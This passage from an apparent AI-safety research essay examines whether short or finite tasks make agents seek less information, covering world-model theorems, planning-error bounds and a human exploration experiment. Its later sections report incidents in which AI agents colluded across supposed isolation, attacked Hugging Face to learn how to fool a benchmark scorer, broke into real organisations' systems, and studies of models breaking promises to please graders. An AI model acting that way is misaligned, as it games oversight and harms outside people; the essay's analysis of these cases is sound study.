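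A well-informed agent with a limited task may therefore leave its world model unchanged. When it does have reason to learn, the facts it lacks will often be too recent, too private or too specific to the task for training to have supplied them. A language model that can read Georgian still has to find out which bag is for Leeds. Whether it looks or guesses depends on its goal, as it would for a less knowledgeable sorter.

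The distinction is less clear if training supplies the inclination to learn as well as the knowledge. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for searching before it answers, and the habit might persist in tasks where searching doesn't help. Reinforcement learning might also give an agent broader aims than its assigned task, such as seeking reward. In either case, it would be hard to predict from the task's wording how much the agent will investigate.

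### What each means for safety

Some dangers depend mainly on what a system already knows. If a model learned in training how to make a dangerous pathogen, it can explain this to someone in a ten-second conversation, even if it has no goal of learning more. Knowledge of how people test AI systems can also help a model recognise a test. Making tasks short or finite offers little protection against these dangers, but removing material from the training data might help.

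Other dangers depend on whether an agent tries to learn more. An agent might read private files that its task does not require, experiment on people to see how they react, or take over computers to improve its own reasoning. A system could know how to do all of these things without ever doing them, so predicting whether it will requires knowing its goals, what it expects to gain and what habits it has acquired.

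Deception can require both general knowledge and knowledge of a specific setting. A model may know from its training that companies keep logs and that busy people skim them. To exploit this, it may also have to find out who reads the logs in a particular office and when. An agent with an hour left has less reason to find this out than one that expects to stay for years.

A proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss shows why the difference matters for policy. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is a reasonable measure of stored knowledge, but Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which an agent is more likely to acquire a habit of seeking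 information. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A company could then stay within the loss limit while training its models to seek out information they lack.

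## Whether longer tasks require more accurate models

An error of one percentage point in an agent's estimate about a road hardly matters when it plans a single delivery, but might ruin a plan for a thousand deliveries. If longer tasks require more accurate models, an agent with a long task and a poor model could benefit from improving the model. Some researchers study this question by proving what an agent must know if it succeeds, and others by calculating how much harm an inaccurate model can do.

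### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues start with how well an agent achieves its goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 90% of the highest probability any agent could reach.

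The proof shows that an observer could work out the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose the van has a 0.7 probability of arriving on time by the coast road, and the observer wants to find this number. The observer sets a goal in which the agent must either flash the van's lights and then be on time on at most *k* of its next ten trips, or sound the horn and then be on time on more than *k*. The lights and horn don't affect the trips, so the agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen.

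If *k* is 6, the van has a 65% chance of being on time more than six times, so the agent should sound the horn. If *k* is 7, the van has a 62% chance of being on time at most seven times, so the agent should flash the lights. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 7 can conclude that the van's probability of being on time for each trip is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 trips instead of ten, the range would be only about one percentage point wide. A less reliable agent, with a failure rate of 0.5, reveals less because it may choose a bet only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

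Each trip adds two sub-goals (taking the road and getting the required result) and the signal adds one more, so ten trips make a goal of depth 21. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone. The policy must therefore contain that model in some form. If *P* is the true transition probability, the error in the reconstructed one is at most

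√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with a failure rate of 0, this gives:

| Goal depth | Largest error if *P* = 0.5 | Largest error if *P* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.045 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.0063 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.00063 |

At depth 2, the bound for *P* = 0.5 is useless, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. Each extra decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times the depth, although for nearly perfect agents and deep goals the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound for *P* = 0.5 falls to 0.1 at depth 501 instead of 51.

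The last column shows that an agent may never have to learn about rare events. Suppose the van's brakes fail on one trip in a thousand. At depth 51, the largest possible error is six times the true probability, so the theorem allows an agent to treat brake failure as impossible. This is reasonable for a goal of that depth, because the brakes have only a 2.5% chance of failing in 25 trips. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true probability requires a depth of 201 if that probability is 0.5, but about 200,000 if it is 0.001.

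However, a longer goal does not by itself require this accuracy. To choose correctly in a single either-or goal, an agent only has to know whether the probability is above or below one switching point, which is about 0.64 when *k* is 6 and there are ten trips. A single goal with a thousand trips also has just one switching point. The agent needs an accurate estimate only if it must choose correctly for every *k*. Ten trips allow ten values of *k*, each with its own switching point, and a thousand trips allow a thousand, with switching points much closer together. With one trip, the agent only has to know whether the probability is above 0.5, and Nayebi notes that goals with one attempt do not require accurate world modelling. The theorem therefore shows that length matters for an agent that has to be ready for many different long goals.

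### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what they saw and used it to plan. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. For each amount of experience, the researchers trained ten agents on different random steps and averaged the results.

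With test goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the reconstructed probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

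Asking deeper questions helped much less when the agent had little experience. Raising the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced agents, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced.

The experiment supports a link between accurate models and success at deep goals, but it does not show that deep goals made any agent learn more. The researchers decided how much experience each agent collected, and the agents acted at random while collecting it. Agents with more experience had better models, which let them succeed at deeper goals.

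### Why a myopic agent needs only rankings

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns myopic agents, which have to achieve every goal at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, knowing its policy does not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

To act optimally, a myopic agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of results it might want. If the probability of each result is the same whichever action the agent takes, every possible list is correct, so the agent's list is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that always takes the coast road when it wants the van to arrive on time acts optimally whether both roads get it there on time in 20% of cases or both do in 90%.

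The argument holds even without exact ties. One could shrink any real differences between the actions almost to nothing and add them to a shared set of probabilities. Every action would keep its rank, but the probabilities could be almost anything.

A myopic agent may still need to know a lot. With 20 states, it might want any of more than a million sets of results, and each set could have a different best action. The agent has to know the best action for each set, but not how likely any action is to succeed.

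For some goals, such as the maintenance robot's long search for an engineer, neither theorem is informative. The first gives no useful bound at depth 1, and the second covers only goals that the agent must achieve at the next step.

### Agents that act at random, see poorly or do well only on average

The original theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

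For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that picks bets by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best agent's chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing. When the failure rate is below 0.5, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the bound is looser. At depth 51, with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 instead of 0.11.

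The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. This is because the goals have no deadline and refer to the real states of the world. After choosing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required attempts, even if it never notices that it has made them. Only the choice of bet requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

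Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. Suppose the van is late on 20% of trips, and the agent can bet either that it will be late on the next trip or that it will be on time on each of the next *s* trips. The probability of seven punctual trips in a row is 0.21, so the agent should bet on those rather than on one late trip. The probability of eight in a row is 0.17, so the agent should switch to betting on the late trip. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at eight can conclude that the van is late on between about 19% and 20% of trips. With bets like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original bound.

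Nayebi's theorem, which requires good performance only on average, gives length a smaller role. In one version, with *N* attempts per bet, the average error is at most

1.73 ÷ √*N* + 1.5 × (average failure rate)

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. With an average failure rate of 0.01, the two main terms add up to 0.19 for 100 attempts and 0.03 for 10,000. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. So an agent that does well on average at very long tasks could still have a slightly inaccurate model, whereas Richens and colleagues can recover an arbitrarily accurate one from an agent that meets its guarantee at every goal.

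Nayebi also considers goals that refer to observations. An agent's success at these goals shows that its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. It does not show which hidden environment the agent is in, because different hidden environments can produce the same observations.

### An agent with a single goal

The agents in these theorems can pursue any goal they receive, up to a certain depth. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what an observer can learn from an agent that is optimal for just one. They assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and treats every possible environment as equally likely. Learning the agent's policy then gives the observer exactly

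*n* × log₂ *m* bits

of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions.

The proof counts policies. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so it has *m*ⁿ possible policies. Swapping the labels on two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to 1/*m*ⁿ of the original set, which provides as much information as the answers to *n* × log₂ *m* yes-or-no questions.

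The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for any discount factor between 0 and 1. It even holds for a horizon of one step, provided that the agent might start in any state. With 20 states and five actions, the policy contains about 46 bits, whatever the agent's horizon. That is far less than one bit for each of the 1,900 free numbers in a complete model.

A longer horizon can still change what the information is about. With one step left, the van's best road depends only on where each road leads next, but with many steps left, it also depends on what the van could do after that. Harwood and colleagues do not cover an agent whose action in a given state changes as its deadline approaches. Such an agent has more policies to choose from, so its policy could contain more information.

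The result and the theorem about myopic agents can both be true, even though a policy that contains 46 bits about the environment must reveal something about it. An example with a single state and two actions shows how. Suppose an agent at the depot chooses between the coast road and the hill road, and an observer knows nothing about how likely each is to get the van to its destination on time. The formula gives 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent chooses the coast road, the observer learns that it is the better road, which rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities. The observer's average estimate for the coast road rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the true probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the hill road's is no higher.

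Even a myopic policy therefore contains information about the world, although it does not narrow the range of any single probability. If an agent has only one goal, a longer horizon does not increase this information.

### How errors build up in a long plan

The other approach is to start with an inaccurate model and work out how badly a plan based on it could go wrong. The classic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the agent knows these rewards, and its model puts at most a proportion ε of the probability on the wrong next states.

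The first reward depends on the current state, so the agent predicts it correctly. By the second reward, the model may be wrong about where the agent is with probability ε, by the third with probability 2ε, and so on. Over *H* steps, the error in the predicted total is therefore at most

ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*H* − 1)) = ε × *H*(*H* − 1) ÷ 2

With an error of 0.01 per step, this is 0 for one step, 0.45 for ten and 49.5 for a hundred. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this rapid growth as the reason some researchers let agents simulate fewer than about ten steps with a learned model. The one-step figure is zero partly because the reward is defined so that it doesn't depend on where the action leads. If it did, even a one-step prediction could be wrong by 0.01.

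The lemma exaggerates the danger in very long tasks, because it keeps adding new errors even after the prediction has gone completely wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculate the true worst case, which is

*H* − (1 − (1 − ε)^*H*) ÷ ε

| Steps | Highest possible reward | Simulation lemma | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
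| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Their worst-case example has two states and can be retold with the van. In reality, the van earns 1 every day and never breaks down, but the agent's model gives it a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good. Over 100 days, the model predicts earnings of 63.4 instead of 100.

An agent may have no reason to correct even a large error in a prediction. If the only alternative is to leave the van in the garage and earn nothing, the agent will use the van whichever model it has. Suppose instead that the agent must commit at the start either to the van or to a contract that pays 0.7 a day. For a ten-day task, the model predicts 9.6 from the van and 7 from the contract, so the agent correctly chooses the van, and correcting the model would gain it nothing. For a 100-day task, the model predicts 63.4 from the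 van and 70 from the contract, so the agent chooses the contract. Correcting the model would lead it to choose the van and earn 30 more.

Over ten days, the error leads to the wrong choice only if the contract pays between 0.96 and 1 a day, but over 100 days it does so if the contract pays between 0.63 and 1 a day. A longer task therefore makes the same error more likely to affect a decision, and more harmful when it does. Lobel and Parr note that the loss from choosing with the wrong model is at most twice the error in the predicted totals, but the actual loss may be zero.

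### When it is better to plan less far ahead

An agent can perform a long task without relying on long predictions. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that an agent with a poor model can do better at a long task by planning as if it were short. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and built models from 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state. They planned with a range of discount factors, but always evaluated the results with a factor of 0.99. An intermediate factor worked best, and the best factor increased with the amount of data.

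They explain this as overfitting, mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. If the discount factor is 0 and each action has a known reward, the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. Harwood and colleagues reach a different result for one-step tasks because their rewards depend on the state an action leads to. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could be best, depending on the transition probabilities. An agent with few observations can then easily pick the wrong one.

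An agent with a long task can therefore cope with a poor model by ignoring the distant future, but it gives up the rewards that longer plans could have brought. A better model would improve its short-term predictions and also make longer plans worth following. Ignoring the distant future also makes horizons harder to infer from behaviour, because an agent with an open-ended goal but little data may act as if it cared only about the next few steps.

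### How length creates variety

An agent that plans for a deadline uses a different value function at each step, because a state may be worth more when there is more time left to benefit from it. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, set out the standard calculation. With *t* steps left, the value of state *s* is

*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + E *V*ₜ₋₁(*s*′) ]

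where *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ the next state. Nothing counts after the deadline, so *V*₀ is zero everywhere. A task with *H* steps therefore uses up to *H* − 1 different value functions that matter, from *V*₁ to *V* with *H* − 1 steps left. Combined with the idea of value equivalence, this suggests that length can itself create variety. Each function adds one constraint for each action in each state, so a longer task can require more of the model to be correct.

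In the bread example, arriving early, on time or late was worth 10, 8 or 0. The true probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gave an average of 6, and so did a wrong model's probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Suppose 10, 8 and 0 are the values with one step left after the trip, and the values with two steps left are 18, 12 and 6. For the second set, the true average is 11.4, but the wrong model gives 13.2. A two-step task uses only the first set of values, so it allows the wrong model. A three-step task uses both sets, and a model must have all three probabilities right to get both averages right.

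By the same count, a task with 20 steps could be enough to determine every transition probability in an environment with 20 states, since each action in each state has 19 free probabilities. But this is an upper bound on how much a task of that length could require, because the value functions may be too similar for each to add a new constraint. Often, after a certain number of steps, one more step adds almost the same amount to the value of every state, so the resulting value function puts almost no new constraint on the probabilities. An agent can also choose the right action without predicting its value exactly.

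In this calculation, the value functions vary because the task has a deadline. An endless task with a constant discount factor never gets closer to its end, so an agent can choose optimally at every step with a single value function. A 1,000-step task could therefore constrain a model more than an endless task would.

An agent can also reach more of the world during a longer task. Efroni and colleagues propose a planning method whose computation is proportional to the number of states the agent could reach within the steps it looks ahead. On a square grid of streets, for example, a van can reach five junctions within one step (counting its starting point), 221 within ten and 20,201 within a hundred. A van with a hundred steps left may therefore need to know about a closed road fifty junctions away, which it could ignore if it had only ten steps left.

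### Having a model and wanting a better one

The theorems about policies show what information an agent must have if it succeeds, but not where it got that information or whether it wants more. An agent with a long task and a poor model may fail. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent that plans badly may also know more than its choices reveal.

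Whether a longer task gives an agent more reason to learn depends on the value of information, which we can calculate for a simple bet. Suppose the van's chance of arriving on time by a given road is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent must bet on whether the van will be on time for more than half of its trips. Without further information, the agent has a 50% chance of being right. If it first learns the van's true chance of arriving on time, its chance of being right rises to 75% for one trip, 88% for nine and 96% for 99.

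Learning is therefore worth more in the longer task, but making the task 99 times as long less than doubles the gain, because the agent can win only one bet. The agent also doesn't need a more accurate estimate, since it only has to know whether the probability is above one half. If the agent instead earned a reward for every punctual trip, the gain from learning would keep growing with the number of trips, as in the investment argument.

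An agent also has no reason to improve its model unless it has some doubt about it. The agent that chose the contract could have earned 30 more with an accurate model. But if it was certain that the van had a 1% chance of breaking down each day, it would have expected to gain nothing by checking the repair records, however long its task.

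## Whether agents with short or finite tasks seek less information

Calculations can't settle how real agents behave, because an agent may fail to learn when it has reason to, or learn without good reason. A psychology experiment comes close to testing the investment argument directly.

### People with one choice and people with six

In the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, people play a series of games with two slot machines. Each machine's average payout stays fixed during a game and changes between games. Individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. The experimenters dictate the first four plays to control what the player knows. The player then has either one free choice or six.

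In some games, the dictated plays have people try one machine once and the other three times. In the rest, they try each machine twice. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, a paper by the task's designers, explains how this separates two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is how much more often people pick the less familiar machine when they have six choices instead of one. Random exploration is the corresponding increase in how often they pick the machine with the lower average when they know both machines equally well. People seem to be looking for information in directed exploration, whereas in random exploration they choose more erratically and learn by accident.

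A player who has only one choice can't use what they learn from it. Some people simply like or dislike unfamiliar options, but *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that their behaviour with one choice provides a baseline that accounts for this preference.

Suppose the left machine paid 50 on its only play, the right machine has averaged 50 over three plays, and the player began with no idea what either would pay. The machines are equally attractive if the player has one choice left, but with six, the player can try one machine and then stay with whichever looks better. Trying the left machine first gains about 2.3 points on each of the five remaining choices, or 11.3 in all. Trying the right one first gains about 0.9 each time, or 4.6 in all, because the player already knows more about it. Trying the left machine first would still be better if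 its single payout had been almost 4 points below the right machine's average.

People seek less information when their horizon is shorter. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants and confirmed that horizon length affects both directed and random exploration. How steeply people discount future rewards correlates with their directed exploration but not with their random exploration. We would expect a link with directed exploration if people seek information for the sake of later rewards, but a correlation can't establish that they do.

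This is the best behavioural evidence for the view that limited goals reward little learning, because the experimenters change only the number of choices in the game. However, it concerns only short horizons. The players have no target at which points stop counting, and they can learn only about the machines.

### Language models on similar tasks

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the Horizon Task to compare human choices with those of several Llama models and of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. A model that has learned to imitate people might explore more with six choices just because people do, whether or not the points matter to it.

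Other studies measure how well models explore but don't isolate the effect of the horizon. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) compares the reward an agent could have collected from what it had discovered with the most it could have collected overall. On this measure, most of the models did no better than a program that acted at random. The exceptions were Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the models tested are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It does illustrate a general difficulty, which is that an agent may explore little because it is bad at exploring rather than because it has little to gain.

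Agents can also misjudge when to stop investigating. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested models on long exploration tasks, including one set in an alien genetics laboratory. When the models could choose when to submit an answer, some stopped too early and others too late. The paper therefore added a version with a fixed number of steps to compare them more fairly.

Two studies from October 2026 varied the length of the tasks used in training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a small language model trained on four-step workflows learned to complete all of them, but then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. Earlier mistakes don't fully explain the drop, because even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model's accuracy after the fourth step was only 69% in the eight-step tasks and 50% in the sixteen-step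 ones. Training on the longer tasks produced high success at every length. The short tasks had apparently taught the model what it needed for short workflows but not all that it needed for longer ones. Longer workflows also produce more material to keep track of, however, so the short training tasks may not be the whole cause.

*Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents that search for information with tools, and raised the limit on tool use as the agents improved. A higher limit allows deeper search and repeated checking, but agents that had a high limit from the start couldn't yet use it well. In their early attempts, they often lost the right line of research and then ended with a long run of useless actions.

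Neither study varies only an agent's horizon and then measures how much information the agent seeks. Such experiments on AI agents are rare, so much of the evidence about finite tasks comes from tests that went wrong.

### A finite task and a very wide search

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Each task was narrow and bounded, and ended when the agent submitted its answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

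According to OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no solution.

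They had good reason for this, since an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained without doing the task. They wanted to learn how this check worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

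Although their tasks were finite, the agents went far outside them to look for information about the scorer. Such information can help an agent pass whichever program it has to break into. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps checking after it has probably succeeded, but these agents had a stronger reason to look further because they expected to fail. A bounded goal gives an agent reason to stop only when it can reach the bound. If the task was impossible, the agent was certain to fail by honest means, but understanding the scorer could let it pass. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

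Some of the agents also risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the others, which the investment argument would not predict. Many of the agents recruited for these experiments had little budget left, and some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag too early. An agent in that position has almost no decisions left that new information could improve.

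The other agents did have such decisions. Suppose an experiment eliminates one agent's remaining 5% chance of passing and raises the chances of 1,200 others by one percentage point each. The group loses 0.05 expected passes and gains 12. Developers can justify research for a million copies of an agent in the same way. Many agents with short tasks can therefore together have as much reason to learn as one agent with a long task, if each cares whether the others succeed. According to METR, these agents joined in because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the inclination.

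Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR read came from agents that had used the message board, so they do not show how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query. The transcripts were also so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. The incident shows that an agent with a finite task can search very widely, but not how often this happens or whether agents with longer tasks would have searched more.

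### Missing a fact, or not acting on it

In other incidents that summer, the agents seemed to take too little interest in their surroundings. In July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Claude again had a finite task, which was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

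Perhaps the models overlooked this fact because their task did not reward them for noticing it. Suppose that finding the secret in a simulation is worth 1 to an agent, breaking into a real company is worth −20, and stopping is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the company is real. If it goes ahead without checking, it expects 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. If it checks first, it will go ahead only in a simulation, so it expects 0.98. Checking is therefore worth 0.40, a large part of the task's value. But if the agent cares only about finding the secret, breaking in is worth 1 either way, so checking is worth nothing, as it was for the investor whose bond paid 4.

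Ignoring whether a target is real is therefore what one would expect from an agent with a narrow goal, however long its task. But the models also had an explicit assurance from the people who set the test. If an agent that cared about real companies took the assurance at face value and put the chance of a real target at one in a million, checking would be worth only 0.00002 to it. It is unclear from these cases which explanation is right. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The most recent incident was the only one in which a model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted.

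An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute separates the explanations better. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. The tasks were again impossible, or nearly so. According to the institute, as reported by Cyber Daily, a set-up error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts.

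For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had attacked out of ignorance, this should have made attacks less frequent, but the attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The model seems to have had the relevant knowledge without acting on it. Similarly, METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

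There are two reasons for caution about the replay. A model may not believe what it is told, and in a test it may treat the claim that a person is real as part of the fiction. It may also apply its knowledge of harm when someone asks about harm, but not in the middle of a technical problem. Still, the replay casts doubt on supplying facts as a remedy, because the agent may not act on them.

### How many short tasks can teach one goal

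The task in ExploitGym was to obtain flags, but the agents put enormous effort into studying a scorer. Their earlier training may explain why. In reinforcement learning, a system typically performs a great many separate tasks, and an automatic grader scores each one. Working out what the grader rewards is therefore useful in nearly all of them, whether a task involves a spreadsheet or a web server.

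In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one experiment, they trained two copies each of the earliest and latest versions on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leaders want the task finished at all costs.

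If a model had learned only what the grader wanted, it might have concluded that everyone else wanted the same thing. Putting the grader and the leaders in conflict removes this ambiguity. The researchers did not state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

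| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These figures also indicate how much each version gains from knowing what its grader rewards. Suppose both kinds of grader are equally likely, and an agent scores 1 when it does what its grader rewards and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the grader scores 0.5 on average. An agent that knows what its grader rewards scores (0.87 + 0.91) ÷ 2 = 0.89 if it responds as the late version did, and 0.58 if it responds as the early version did. The knowledge therefore adds 0.39 for the late version and 0.08 for the early one, so a model of this kind gains more from information about its grader as training continues.

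On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some versions, both early and late, also searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts. They sought this information during short, finite coding tasks that did not ask about the grader.

The researchers also tested all four versions on neutral questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leaders, stayed about the same. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two. In a separate comparison, Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, and a version that other researchers had trained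 to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

Why would such a tendency spread? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation that George Price devised around 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change. In its simplest form, and if training reinforces each attempt in proportion to its reward, then

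change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose an agent looks for information about the grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.51 and the covariance between looking and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. After one round of training, the agent looks for this information in about 11.8% of attempts. If the two average rewards stay the same, it does so in 81% after twenty rounds.

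The equation requires only that the trait be correlated with the reward. If an agent happens to write more careful code in the attempts where it looks for information about the grader, rewarding that code can also make the looking more common. *Trait Hitchhiking* found that, in small language models, traits the reward did not target also became more common when they were correlated with the reward.

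Variety in training may favour general habits over specialised ones. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. A trick that works for only one kind of task gets 2% stronger each time that kind comes up, and the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets 1% stronger every round. If all the tasks are of one kind, the trick ends up far stronger than the habit. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds, each trick gets ten rounds and grows by 22%, while the habit grows about 21,000-fold. This assumes that practising the habit on one kind of task strengthens it on the others.

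*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a more general account called Trait Selection Decomposition, which divides the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. The researchers checked the method on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The variety of tasks may therefore affect a system's goals as well as how much of the world it has to model.

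### The task an agent has and the goal it has learned

The agents in these incidents all had limited tasks, but their goals may have been broader. If an ExploitGym agent wanted only to pass its own test, the incident is strong evidence that even a narrow, bounded goal can give an agent reason to seek information very broadly. The incident is weak evidence about such goals if training had given the agent a wider one, such as satisfying graders in general or helping other agents.

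The agents that sacrificed their own chances fit the second reading better, but this isn't conclusive. An agent whose only goal is to pass, and which is certain that it can't, loses nothing by helping others, so even a slight inclination to help would be enough to make it do so. In July, METR called for investigations into how such behaviour arises in training, but the scope it later agreed with OpenAI left that question out.

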